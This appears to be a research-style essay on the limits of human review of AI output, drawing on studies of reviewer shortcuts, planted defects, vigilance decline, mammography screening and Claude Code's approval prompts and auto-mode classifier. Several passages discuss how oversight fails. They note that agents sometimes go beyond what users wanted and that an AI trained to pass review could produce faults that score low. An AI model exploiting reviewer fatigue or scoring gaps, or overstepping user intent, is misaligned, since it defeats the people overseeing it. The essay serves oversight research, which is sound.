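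Suppose that, for the migration, an analyst has interviewed several experienced database engineers and watched less experienced reviewers at work. The invented results below show what the interviews and observations might yield together.

| Difficult judgement | Common error and its cause | Cue that experts use | What the tool must make possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this report need a close look? | Approving on sight, because nearly all reports are fine | Whether anyone can undo the next step | Seeing, before anything else, that a deletion follows |
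| What did the script do with bad data? | Taking the skipped dates for routine error handling | Whether skipped records go anywhere | Following one unreadable record through the script |
| Did every record arrive? | Opening records in the new database, which cannot show absent ones | The difference between the two counts | Finding every old record that has no counterpart |
| Is the shortfall harmless? | Assuming that the agent removed duplicates, the usual cause | Whether the missing records have something in common | Seeing that all 40 hold dates in an old format |

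The last column says what the reviewer must be able to do and leaves the display open. A list, a chart or a warning might each let a reviewer find the unmatched records, and the team can test which works best. The last row is also the kind of finding that justifies the interviews. A developer working alone would probably think of comparing counts, but might not know that reviewers who see a gap explain it away as duplicates. (An abstraction hierarchy, which maps what the work itself must achieve, gives designers a different starting point.)

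The table doesn't show how often each error occurs. Four rows could describe one common failure and three rare ones, and an expert's memory is unreliable for judging how often errors happen.

### What people say about reviewing AI work

Researchers have begun to study how people review AI output, mostly with looser methods than these. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists the mental demands on someone who approves an agent's actions. The person has to assess each decision as an expert would, anticipate unintended results, follow a plan with many steps, search several sources, and keep in mind the agent's goals, current state and earlier actions. The list is a reasonable draft of a task diagram, but it can't show which demands people fail to meet.

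The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, published in June 2026, come closer. Of the four forms of oversight they found, developers rarely practised live monitoring. Most of what they said concerned the final review, where they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed code, summaries and stated reasons for anything that looked wrong.
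- They trusted the agent more in areas they did not know.

Each shortcut suggests a place where reviews could fail. Someone who checks only the plan will miss departures from it. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code looked legitimate. They had access to the code and paid attention to it, but may not have been able to tell good Go from bad. Another developer gave two agents the same task and took their agreement as a sign of safety, which is weak evidence if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

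The study used semi-structured interviews, not cognitive task analysis. The researchers asked developers how they generally worked with agents and grouped the answers into themes. They did not reconstruct the decisions that led to specific missed errors, so the interviews don't show how often a shortcut lets a defect through. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which may be why they could skip live monitoring.

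*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) also began with interviews. Twelve regular users of generative AI recalled times when they had accepted its output without careful evaluation. Some had done so deliberately, because the stakes were low or time was short. One said the problem was discipline rather than awareness. Others realised it only afterwards, including a user who discovered that an article the AI had cited did not exist. The interviewers asked about particular occasions, as in the critical decision method, but did not build timelines or probe each decision, so this too was an interview study.

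Fluent writing can hide errors from people who are looking for them. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators rated answers from four chatbots over three rounds. They tended to give credit for length and for the number of references, even when the references were outdated, irrelevant or impossible to open. They also confused separate criteria, for instance by marking an answer down on correctness because it lacked depth. One question asked about changes introduced by a UNESCO charter that does not exist. Google's Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway, and no evaluator objected. The study was a rating exercise with written comments, again without a cognitive task analysis. All three evaluators and the two analysts who interpreted their ratings belonged to the research team, so the results are evidence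 that such errors happen but not much evidence of how common they are.

### Planting errors to see where a review stops

Self-report is limited because reviewers can't describe errors they never noticed. Researchers can get around this by planting errors in known places and recording what reviewers do. Dissanayake and colleagues ran such an experiment after their interviews. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a "silent" defect that the checks did not catch in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

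One task involved a running total of a customer's charges, with a planted defect that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose the defect, nor would testing a cancelled charge, though that test would relate to the task. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. Few of the 43 misses were due to laziness. Participants relied on the supplied checks alone in only six. In 23, they ran further checks, but only generic ones, such as running the same example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In five, they tested a real risk, but the wrong one. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. In the last four, they recognised the defect but failed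 to fix it.

Interviews alone would have given a misleading picture of these failures. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses, so if asked where they needed help, most would presumably have said that they didn't. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Of the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves more thorough on the one they caught.

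According to the logs, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Counting keystrokes or mouse movements would therefore have been a poor measure of oversight. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish hits from misses, and gaze did not do so reliably, although eye-tracking of radiologists can distinguish tumours they never looked at from those they looked at and dismissed.

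After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checking (91% in both halves), but their checks more often addressed the task's requirements, and they more often understood the results. This fits Berger and colleagues' suggestion that feedback helps people work with AI. But everyone received the feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement.

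The planted defects limit how far these numbers generalize. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% in another, so a different set of tasks could have changed the totals considerably. The exercises were also short, and at least one participant described them as low-stakes.

### Supplying one step at a time

Results like these can be turned into a rough prediction of where help would pay. If a reviewer has to get through several stages in order, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage:

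- P(defect fixed) = p1 × p2 × p3 × p4 × p5

Here each p is the share of reviews that get through a stage, out of those that reached it. Help that makes one stage certain divides the total by the current p for that stage, so the greatest gain comes from the stage with the lowest p. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 26 of the 71 tasks (37%) passed through all five stages. (Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, which the table leaves out.)

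| Stage | Tasks that got through | Predicted share fixed if nobody failed here |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the supplied tests | 65 of 71 | 40% |
| Ran a check relevant to the task | 40 of 65 | 60% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 of 40 | 42% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 of 35 | 43% |
| Fixed it | 26 of 30 | 42% |

By this estimate, the bottleneck is choosing what to check. A reminder to check more carefully would help little, because nearly everyone was already checking. A list of requirements that no test had covered might help a lot. A tool that gave every reviewer the revealing evidence would help even more, because it would take care of the first three stages and raise the predicted share to 74%.

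Those predictions are probably too high. The people who reached the revealing evidence were likely more skilled, and others might not have understood it. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Dissanayake and colleagues did not test any kind of help, so the table is only a guide to what to try first.

An experiment can show where reviewers fail by helping them with different steps. For the migration, a researcher would randomly assign reviewers to get no help, a warning that an irreversible deletion follows, an explanation of the script, the two row counts, or the row counts with a request to explain the gap. If the correction rate jumps when reviewers get the counts, they lacked evidence. If it barely rises until the researcher also asks them to explain the gap, they had the evidence but misjudged it.

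Reviewers also need to see migrations that lost nothing, because any hint may make people more suspicious, and a tool that leads them to reject good work does harm that the correction rate doesn't measure. One group should get a display of similar size with irrelevant content, in case having more to read makes people slow down. The researcher should also test some kinds of help in combination. If 20% of reviewers would find the gap unaided, and 20% of those would interpret it correctly, only 4% catch the error. Fixing either weakness alone raises this to 20%, which might make the tool look disappointing, while fixing both could in principle raise it to 100%.

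### Working out the most useful tip from records

Testing dozens of possible kinds of help in experiments is expensive. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) presents a method for choosing among them using records of past decisions. The method looks for the single tip, in the form "in this situation, do that", that would most improve people's results if they followed it.

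It relies on a quantity from reinforcement learning, Q*(s, a), which is the total score a person can expect after taking action a in situation s and then acting perfectly from that point on. For each recorded situation in which a tip applies:

- Gain from the tip = Q*(s, the tip's action) − Q*(s, the person's action)

The algorithm adds up these gains over all the records and picks the tip with the largest total. It will therefore pick a tip that corrects a rarer mistake that ruins the outcome over one that corrects a frequent mistake that does little harm. The calculation assumes that people who follow the tip will still face roughly the same situations as before. Bastani and colleagues found this to be a good approximation in their experiments.

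The researchers tested the method on a game in which players manage a virtual kitchen, assigning a chef, a sous-chef and a server to chop, cook and plate four burgers as quickly as possible. In the harder version, the chef leaves after two rounds. They recorded 172 people playing it and generated tips from the records. They then randomly assigned 1,011 new players to receive one of three tips or none.

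| Source of the tip | Tip for the kitchen without a chef |
|---|---|
| The algorithm | Server should cook twice |
| The most popular choice among earlier players | Server should cook once |
| The most frequent difference from perfect play | Sous-chef should plate twice |

By the last round, 19% of the players with the algorithm's tip played perfectly, compared with less than 1% in every other group. Players given the tip based on the most frequent difference did worse than players given no tip. That tip was about plating, which comes at the end, after the delay at the cooking stage has already hurt performance. In an easier version of the game, with 1,317 players, the algorithm's tip again worked best, but by a smaller margin. With that tip, 35% played perfectly, compared with 24–29% in the other groups.

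The earlier players chose the popular tip even though they had just finished the game and the best tip was on their list of 13 or 14. They correctly saw that the server should cook more, but underestimated by how much. In the easier version, their favourite was "Strategically leave some workers idle", which is true but too vague to act on. New players also followed the earlier players' advice more readily than the algorithm's, probably because it matched their intuitions. Reviewers who are interviewed may be wrong in the same way about what would help them, and a tool built on their answers could still be popular.

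Using the method on AI review would be harder because Bastani and colleagues chose a game for which they could compute perfect play, and nobody can compute perfect code review. A developer could approximate it by planting errors and recording which checks reviewers ran, in what order, and whether each could have revealed the error. For migrations, the resulting tip might be to compare the row counts before opening any individual record. Such a tip identifies an action reviewers should have taken, whereas the measure of unused information by Guo and colleagues identifies facts that people's decisions do not reflect.

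### Explanations that anticipate a misconception

When a reviewer has the evidence but misreads it, a designer might try to predict the misreading and address it directly. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this. One model recommends an answer. A second, trained on the choices of unassisted people, predicts the wrong answer a person is most likely to give. The system then finds where the two answers differ, and a language model puts the difference into words.

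Participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. One such person, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system's explanation was that many people would choose resistance training for her, which might build more muscle, but that pilates would do more for her flexibility. An ordinary explanation listed only the advantages of pilates.

The analysis covered 628 people in five groups. Each person did five tasks alone, 14 with whatever help their group received, and five more alone. The simulated AI was right on ten of the 14 assisted tasks. On the final five tasks, people who had seen the contrast with a predicted error scored 47%, compared with 39% after ordinary explanations and 32% with no AI. They had learned something about choosing exercises and retained it at least until the end of the session.

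It's less clear whether predicting the error caused the improvement. When the system contrasted its answer with a randomly chosen alternative, people later scored 41%, and the difference from 47% was not quite statistically significant. The researchers point out that even a random exercise was often a sensible choice, which would shrink the difference. They also used one model of the average person, although people's choices varied widely.

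The results during the assisted tasks are less encouraging for oversight. Accuracy was about the same with the predicted contrast (56%) as with ordinary explanations (58%), and in both groups people followed the AI 58% of the time when it was wrong. On the tasks where the AI was wrong, people chose correctly 14% of the time across all the groups with AI help, compared with 29% for people without AI. The explanations taught people something about the task but didn't make them better at catching the AI's mistakes. The design made this a severe test, though, because whenever the AI recommended a wrong exercise, the alternative it argued against was also wrong, and usually worse.

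All of these explanations also included the AI's verdict. Buçinca and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a version that leaves out the verdict and only points out a consideration the person is likely to overlook. For the migration, the AI could point out that reviewers often assume a shortfall in records comes from removing duplicates, and that all 40 missing records hold dates in the same old format.

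## Missing rare errors in a large volume of output

An explanation doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't read it. Someone who gets dozens of migration reports a day, nearly all of them fine, may approve the faulty one at a glance. Psychologists have found two reasons for such misses. Attention declines during long periods of monitoring, and people overlook more targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to look at each item.

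### Long sessions

In the 1940s, the psychologist N. H. Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock-like hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. They missed more of these double jumps after the first half hour, a decline now called the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

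Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, the usual framework, separates an observer's sensitivity (how well they can tell a target from a non-target) from their criterion (how much evidence they need before reporting a target). A tired observer might discriminate less well, or might discriminate as well as before but report only the obvious cases. Klein and Feltmate discuss a third possibility, that the observer has stopped looking for a while. Researchers can rarely distinguish these explanations cleanly from the data, which is a problem for designers because a clearer display won't help someone whose attention has lapsed.

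Much AI review also differs from Mackworth's task because a report stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, while the clock hand's jump lasted only a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments and medical screening. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed how 360 specialists read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The share of cancers they found did not fall over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. The share of women they called back fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th case, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Their reading time also fell, from 74 seconds per woman to 55.

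These data are observational. But in one arm of the trial, the two readers of each batch worked through it in opposite orders and both showed the same trend, so easier cases at the end cannot explain the trend. The specialists also chose their own pace and breaks. An engineer who watches an agent work in real time can choose neither, and is in a position closer to that of Mackworth's observers.

### Rare faults

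People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Suppose that an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are faulty, and that the reviewer never rejects a sound one.

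| Reviewer | Faulty outputs approved | Decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 7% of faults | 7 | 99.93% |
| Misses 30% of faults | 30 | 99.70% |
| Approves everything unread | 100 | 99.00% |

The second reviewer lets through more than four times as many faults as the first, but their accuracy differs by less than a quarter of a percentage point, so anyone who judges reviewers by accuracy will hardly notice the extra missed faults.

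Some of this caution about reporting rare things is sensible. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should reject an output only when:

- P(evidence, if faulty) / P(evidence, if sound) > (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here p is the share of outputs that are faulty. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1 when half of the outputs are faulty and 99 when 1% are. So a suspicious detail that justifies a rejection in the first case may fall far short of justifying one in the second. But losing 40 customers' records is far worse than taking a second look at a sound migration. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold at 1% is back to 1. People miss too many faults when they adjust to how rare faults are but not enough to how harmful they are.

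Experts show the effect too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service. They spread them over nine months, so cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in one sitting, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20%, against 27%), which is consistent with a stricter criterion for flagging a case, although the difference could be due to chance.

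The second reading was openly a test, so the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They add that a cleaner experiment isn't possible because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer.

Other researchers have found the effect in searches for letters, driving hazards, skin lesions and weapons in baggage. It may be much stronger for the rarest targets. In an airport-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no effect even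 in novices, perhaps because the task was easy. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some misses happen because people have pressed "absent" so often that they press it too soon out of habit. In simple tasks, people can catch such slips if they can correct their last answer, so a short undo period after each approval might be worth adding.

The two mechanisms may overlap. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of 1,420 displays. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People whose minds had wandered missed more targets, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. Dewis and colleagues don't claim that it explains the whole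 effect, since their best models were only slightly better than the alternatives and two decades of research point to other causes as well. If they are even partly right, people who review mostly sound outputs need a reason to stay engaged as much as they need a reminder that faults exist.

### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents put people in much the same position. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and described how people stop paying close attention to what they approve as "approval fatigue". By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

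A high acceptance rate does not prove inattention, since a perfect reviewer would accept 99% of commands if 1% were dangerous. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which is stronger evidence, although people may reject a plan because they want something different, not because they found a fault.

In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An AI classifier that Anthropic had built to replace the prompts blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the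 session had run.

The counts also show how far the testers could have corrected the classifier.

| | Testers caught it | Testers approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that the classifier also caught. Even always choosing correctly between the tester's decision and the classifier's would have stopped only 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than the classifier alone. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that inattentive people are unlikely to catch what an AI misses.

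Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default in its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and those who reached 50 prompts may have differed from those who saw the dangerous command early. Anthropic also doesn't describe a comparison in which testers judged the same commands with nothing else to do, which matters because these testers were trying to finish a coding task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* makes the general point that the person who must approve each of an agent's steps is also using the agent to get their own work done, which every prompt delays.

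People also bypass the prompts. As of June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A prompt that annoys people enough may therefore reduce oversight, because the rules they write to avoid it can also let through commands they would have wanted to see.

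### Time as the limit

Most people could presumably recognise a clearly dangerous command if they stopped to think about it. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the more central case for scalable oversight is an AI that takes a great many actions, each of which a person could eventually understand, but only with more time than anyone has to spend on it. Discussions of the subject usually imagine an AI whose actions no human could understand. In the essay's case, an assistant's aim is to achieve the same quality of review in less human time, or better review in the same time.

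At five minutes each, reviewing 10,000 outputs takes 833 hours, or about 21 weeks of full-time work for one person. At an hour each, it takes nearly five years. A project therefore has to set a budget per action, which determines how subtle a fault its reviewers can find. According to the essay, this is likely to apply in particular to the first very powerful models, because they may not be much more capable than people. A dangerous action by such a model seems unlikely to escape a review that used the whole project's budget, but it could quite plausibly escape a five-minute one.

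The essay also distinguishes two ways human review can be too slow. Reviewers may get through too few outputs (low throughput), or each answer may arrive too late (high latency). Hiring more reviewers fixes low throughput but not high latency, and an agent that waits an hour for permission will be much less useful. For training, the essay suggests that developers may end up wanting far fewer human judgements of far higher quality, depending on how efficiently large models learn from each one.

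On this view, comparing row counts in the migration is valuable mainly because it is quick. A patient reviewer could find the 40 missing customers by looking up all 10,000 old records by hand. But more time doesn't help someone who spends it on the wrong check, as many participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did. The essay also acknowledges that for a sufficiently subtle fault, there is no practical difference between a slow review and an impossible one, because the review would take more work than the whole project.

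### Thirty years of computer help with mammograms

In breast screening, experts are short of time and must find rare cancers in a large volume of scans. The field has used AI assistants for longer than almost any other, and its history shows what can happen when designers build them to help with the wrong step.

In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody divided radiologists' misses into three kinds. In a search error, the radiologist never looks at the tumour. In a recognition error, they look at it but do not register it as suspicious. In a decision error, they examine it and wrongly dismiss it. Computer-aided detection, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 1998, mainly addressed search errors by marking suspicious areas on the image so that the radiologist would look there.

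Seven American screening facilities adopted computer-aided detection software between 1998 and 2002. Their radiologists called patients back after 10.1% of mammograms before the change and 13.2% after it, or about 31 more patients per 1,000 mammograms. Biopsies rose by a fifth. The number of cancers found went from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms, a difference well within chance.

A much larger comparison, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015), was no more encouraging. It covered digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, about 496,000 with the software and 130,000 without. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography* reports no difference in sensitivity (the share of cancers that screening catches), specificity (the share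 of healthy women it clears) or the detection of invasive cancer. Radiologists using the software did find more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts.

This is partly due to a mistaken assumption that radiologists miss cancers mainly because they don't look in the right place. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that only 24–36% of missed targets in mammography come from a failure to search the right area. Marking the image does little for the rest, because the radiologist has already looked there. Even so, preventing every search error would have raised sensitivity at the seven facilities from 80.4% before the software to between 85% and 87%. With the software, it rose to 84.0%. That might be most of the possible gain or might be luck, since the facilities saw only 156 cancers in that period. The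 larger study found no difference, which makes luck more likely.

The other problem was false marks. Screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, so software that marked just one mammogram in ten would still be wrong at least 96% of the time. Radiologists who see that many false marks can either follow them up, which fits the extra callbacks, or learn to disregard them. (AI critics that look for flaws in other models' work raise false alarms too.)

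Hupse and colleagues studied a later design that displayed nothing until the radiologist selected a spot on the image, and then gave a suspicion score for that spot. This helps with recognition and decision errors, because the radiologist has already found the spot and wants help interpreting it, but it cannot help with a tumour that the radiologist never looks at.

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide how much human attention each case should get. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either this standard reading or an AI group. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings for the readers. Examinations scoring 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the AI group needed 44% less reading,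 which would mean only about one examination in eight got a second reader.

Less reading might have meant more missed cancers. The main test was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which screening does not detect and which come to light before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported it in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

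| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise interval cancers by more than 20%. The best estimate was a 12% fall, with a range of uncertainty from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial narrowly met its goal because the top of that range was below 20%.

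Some of the gain in sensitivity may not benefit patients. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 1.4, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers therefore would not have surfaced within two years. They could be cancers that later screening would have found at a worse stage, or cancers that would never have caused harm. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel leans towards a real benefit, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

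The MASAI software did both sorting and marking, so the trial cannot separate their effects. It was also a far newer kind of software than the programs of 1998, so better detection may explain as much as the change of role. Using AI for a second judgement has also worked well in this field. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study in which AI served as an independent third reader alongside two radiologists who did not see its results. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had picked it out. The three readers did better than the usual two.

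### Sorting AI outputs by risk

A developer could copy MASAI by having a model score each AI output and sending the high scores to careful human review. Let s be the share of faulty outputs that the score sends to review, and m the reviewer's miss rate on that pile. If nobody reads the rest:

- Share of faults that slip through = 1 − s × (1 − m)

Mammography provides some realistic values for s. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the software on past Norwegian examinations. The version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0% of the interval cancers. A newer version raised the share for screen-detected cancers to 93.5% but left the share for interval cancers almost unchanged. The score was much better at picking out cancers that radiologists also found than those they missed.

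Suppose the score flags 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs for review, and reviewers miss 12% of the faults among them, as the radiologists did when cancers were common. If the score flags 87 of the 100 faults, 23 are missed overall. Someone who reads everything and misses 30% of the faults would miss 30 and take ten times as long. If the score flags only 45 faults, about 60 are missed. The score must flag about 80% of the faults to match reading everything. The 12% miss rate is also optimistic, because fewer than one in ten of the flagged outputs would be faulty, compared with half of the radiologists' cases.

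Sorting therefore saves a great deal of time but makes the review depend on the score. Reading the low-risk pile lightly, as the Swedish radiologists did, offers some protection, but less than it seems to. If 13 of 9,000 outputs are faulty, the rate is about 0.14%, and players of the airport game found only about a quarter of items that rare. Slowly reviewing a random sample from the low-risk pile would at least let the developer estimate how many faults the score is missing. Unlike a tumour, which cannot adapt to the software that scores it, an AI system trained to pass review might learn to produce faults that score low.

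### Smaller batches and planted faults

The evidence supports shorter sessions only for some kinds of review. Breaks helped Mackworth's observers, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment did worse after 50 prompts. But the mammography specialists found as many cancers late in a session as early, and their false alarms rose again after each break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend uninterrupted sessions whose length the expert chooses. In reviews of AI output, a false alarm means that sound work is sent back for correction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests rotating reviewers to protect their attention, but reviewers who rotate have to learn afresh what each agent is doing. Breaks and rotation probably suit live monitoring and streams of prompts better than a queue of finished work.

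Several other simple ideas have failed to reduce the low-prevalence effect in the laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists some of them: making people wait before they can answer, filming them, and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they have not looked at. The effect did disappear when researchers asked which item looked most like a target instead of whether a target was present. But this question makes people pick an item in every image, and the effect came back when a follow-up experiment then asked whether the chosen item really was a target. A developer who asks reviewers to name the most suspicious part of each output should expect the same problem when reviewers then decide whether that part is really an error.

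Planting known targets has worked better. Airports already do this by projecting fictitious weapons into images of real luggage, mainly to train and monitor screeners. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T among Ls, with a target in 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays that contained a target, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the real targets without increasing false alarms. Spreading these displays out worked as well as inserting one block of 50 displays in the middle, half of them with targets. A further experiment suggested that planted targets help because they make targets seem more common, not because of the feedback.

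However, when people searched for two kinds of target, planting one kind more often mainly helped them find that kind. Planting cases of lost records might therefore help reviewers spot lost records but do little to help them spot security holes. The faults that worry developers most may also be ones that nobody has thought to plant. The evidence on false alarms is mixed too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that they rose in an earlier study that used bursts of frequent targets. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two readers.

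Planting faults also takes time. Raising the share of faulty outputs from 1% to 10% in a stream of 10,000 would take 1,000 planted faults, which would add 83 hours of review at five minutes each. Raising it to 50% would nearly double the total work. Someone also has to make the faults realistic and keep them from doing harm when a reviewer approves them. Evans and colleagues had to invent patient names and records and keep the planted cases out of official reports. Anthropic's task was easier because it could change the text of a prompt without changing the command. Besides helping a developer diagnose where a review fails, planted faults provide a running estimate of how often reviewers miss faults.

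### Fewer prompts

The last remedy is to ask people less often. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks actions that could do damage. When it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user gets manual prompts again. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get a harmful action approved.

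In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, it would block about 40 harmless actions and miss 17 dangerous ones. The human testers would miss 86 at their rate in the experiment. In real use, among sessions flagged by a safety system, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. Users choose their own mode, though, so the difference may partly reflect the tasks they use each mode for.

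Anthropic acknowledges that the change is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. In most of the misses that its researchers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Users can judge what they meant to allow better than any classifier can, so whether they meant to permit this deletion is a good question to keep for them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which would include deleting the old customer database.

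## Displays that show what the AI's work must satisfy

A reviewer who pays full attention to the deletion of the old customer database may still approve it, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. The agent reports success, and every record in the new database is correct. Ecological interface design is a method of building displays that show the constraints of the work, so a person can see directly when something violates one. In the migration, the constraint is that every record taken from the old database must reach the new one.

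### Control rooms and unforeseen faults

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed the method around 1990 for control rooms, such as those in nuclear power plants. Automatic controllers ran the plant most of the time, while operators watched and took over when something failed. According to *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014), the aim was to help operators cope with complex systems and with events the automation's designers had not anticipated. No procedure covers such an event, so operators have to improvise from their understanding of how the plant works.

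A typical control room had a separate dial for each sensor. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) explains that these interfaces usually contained all the necessary data but did not arrange them so that the important relations stood out. *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1990) illustrates the problem with an imagined person who ties their shoes by typing commands to two robot arms. The person cannot see the shoe and has to read 15 dials, which give three coordinates for each lace, each arm and the shoe. They would struggle to tell that a lace had snapped.

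Someone reviewing the migration from an agent's log is in much the same position. The log lists the agent's steps in order, but the reviewer has to know which two numbers to compare and where to find them.

The word "ecological" comes from the psychologist James Gibson's theory that people directly perceive what their surroundings allow them to do. For instance, someone can see that a ledge would make a good seat without first measuring its height.

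### Three kinds of behaviour and three principles

Rasmussen had earlier distinguished three ways people control a system. Skill-based behaviour is smooth and almost automatic, like steering a car. Rule-based behaviour follows a learned link between a cue and an action, like braking at a red light. Knowledge-based behaviour means reasoning from an understanding of how the system works. It is slow and prone to error, but people must rely on it when a situation is new.

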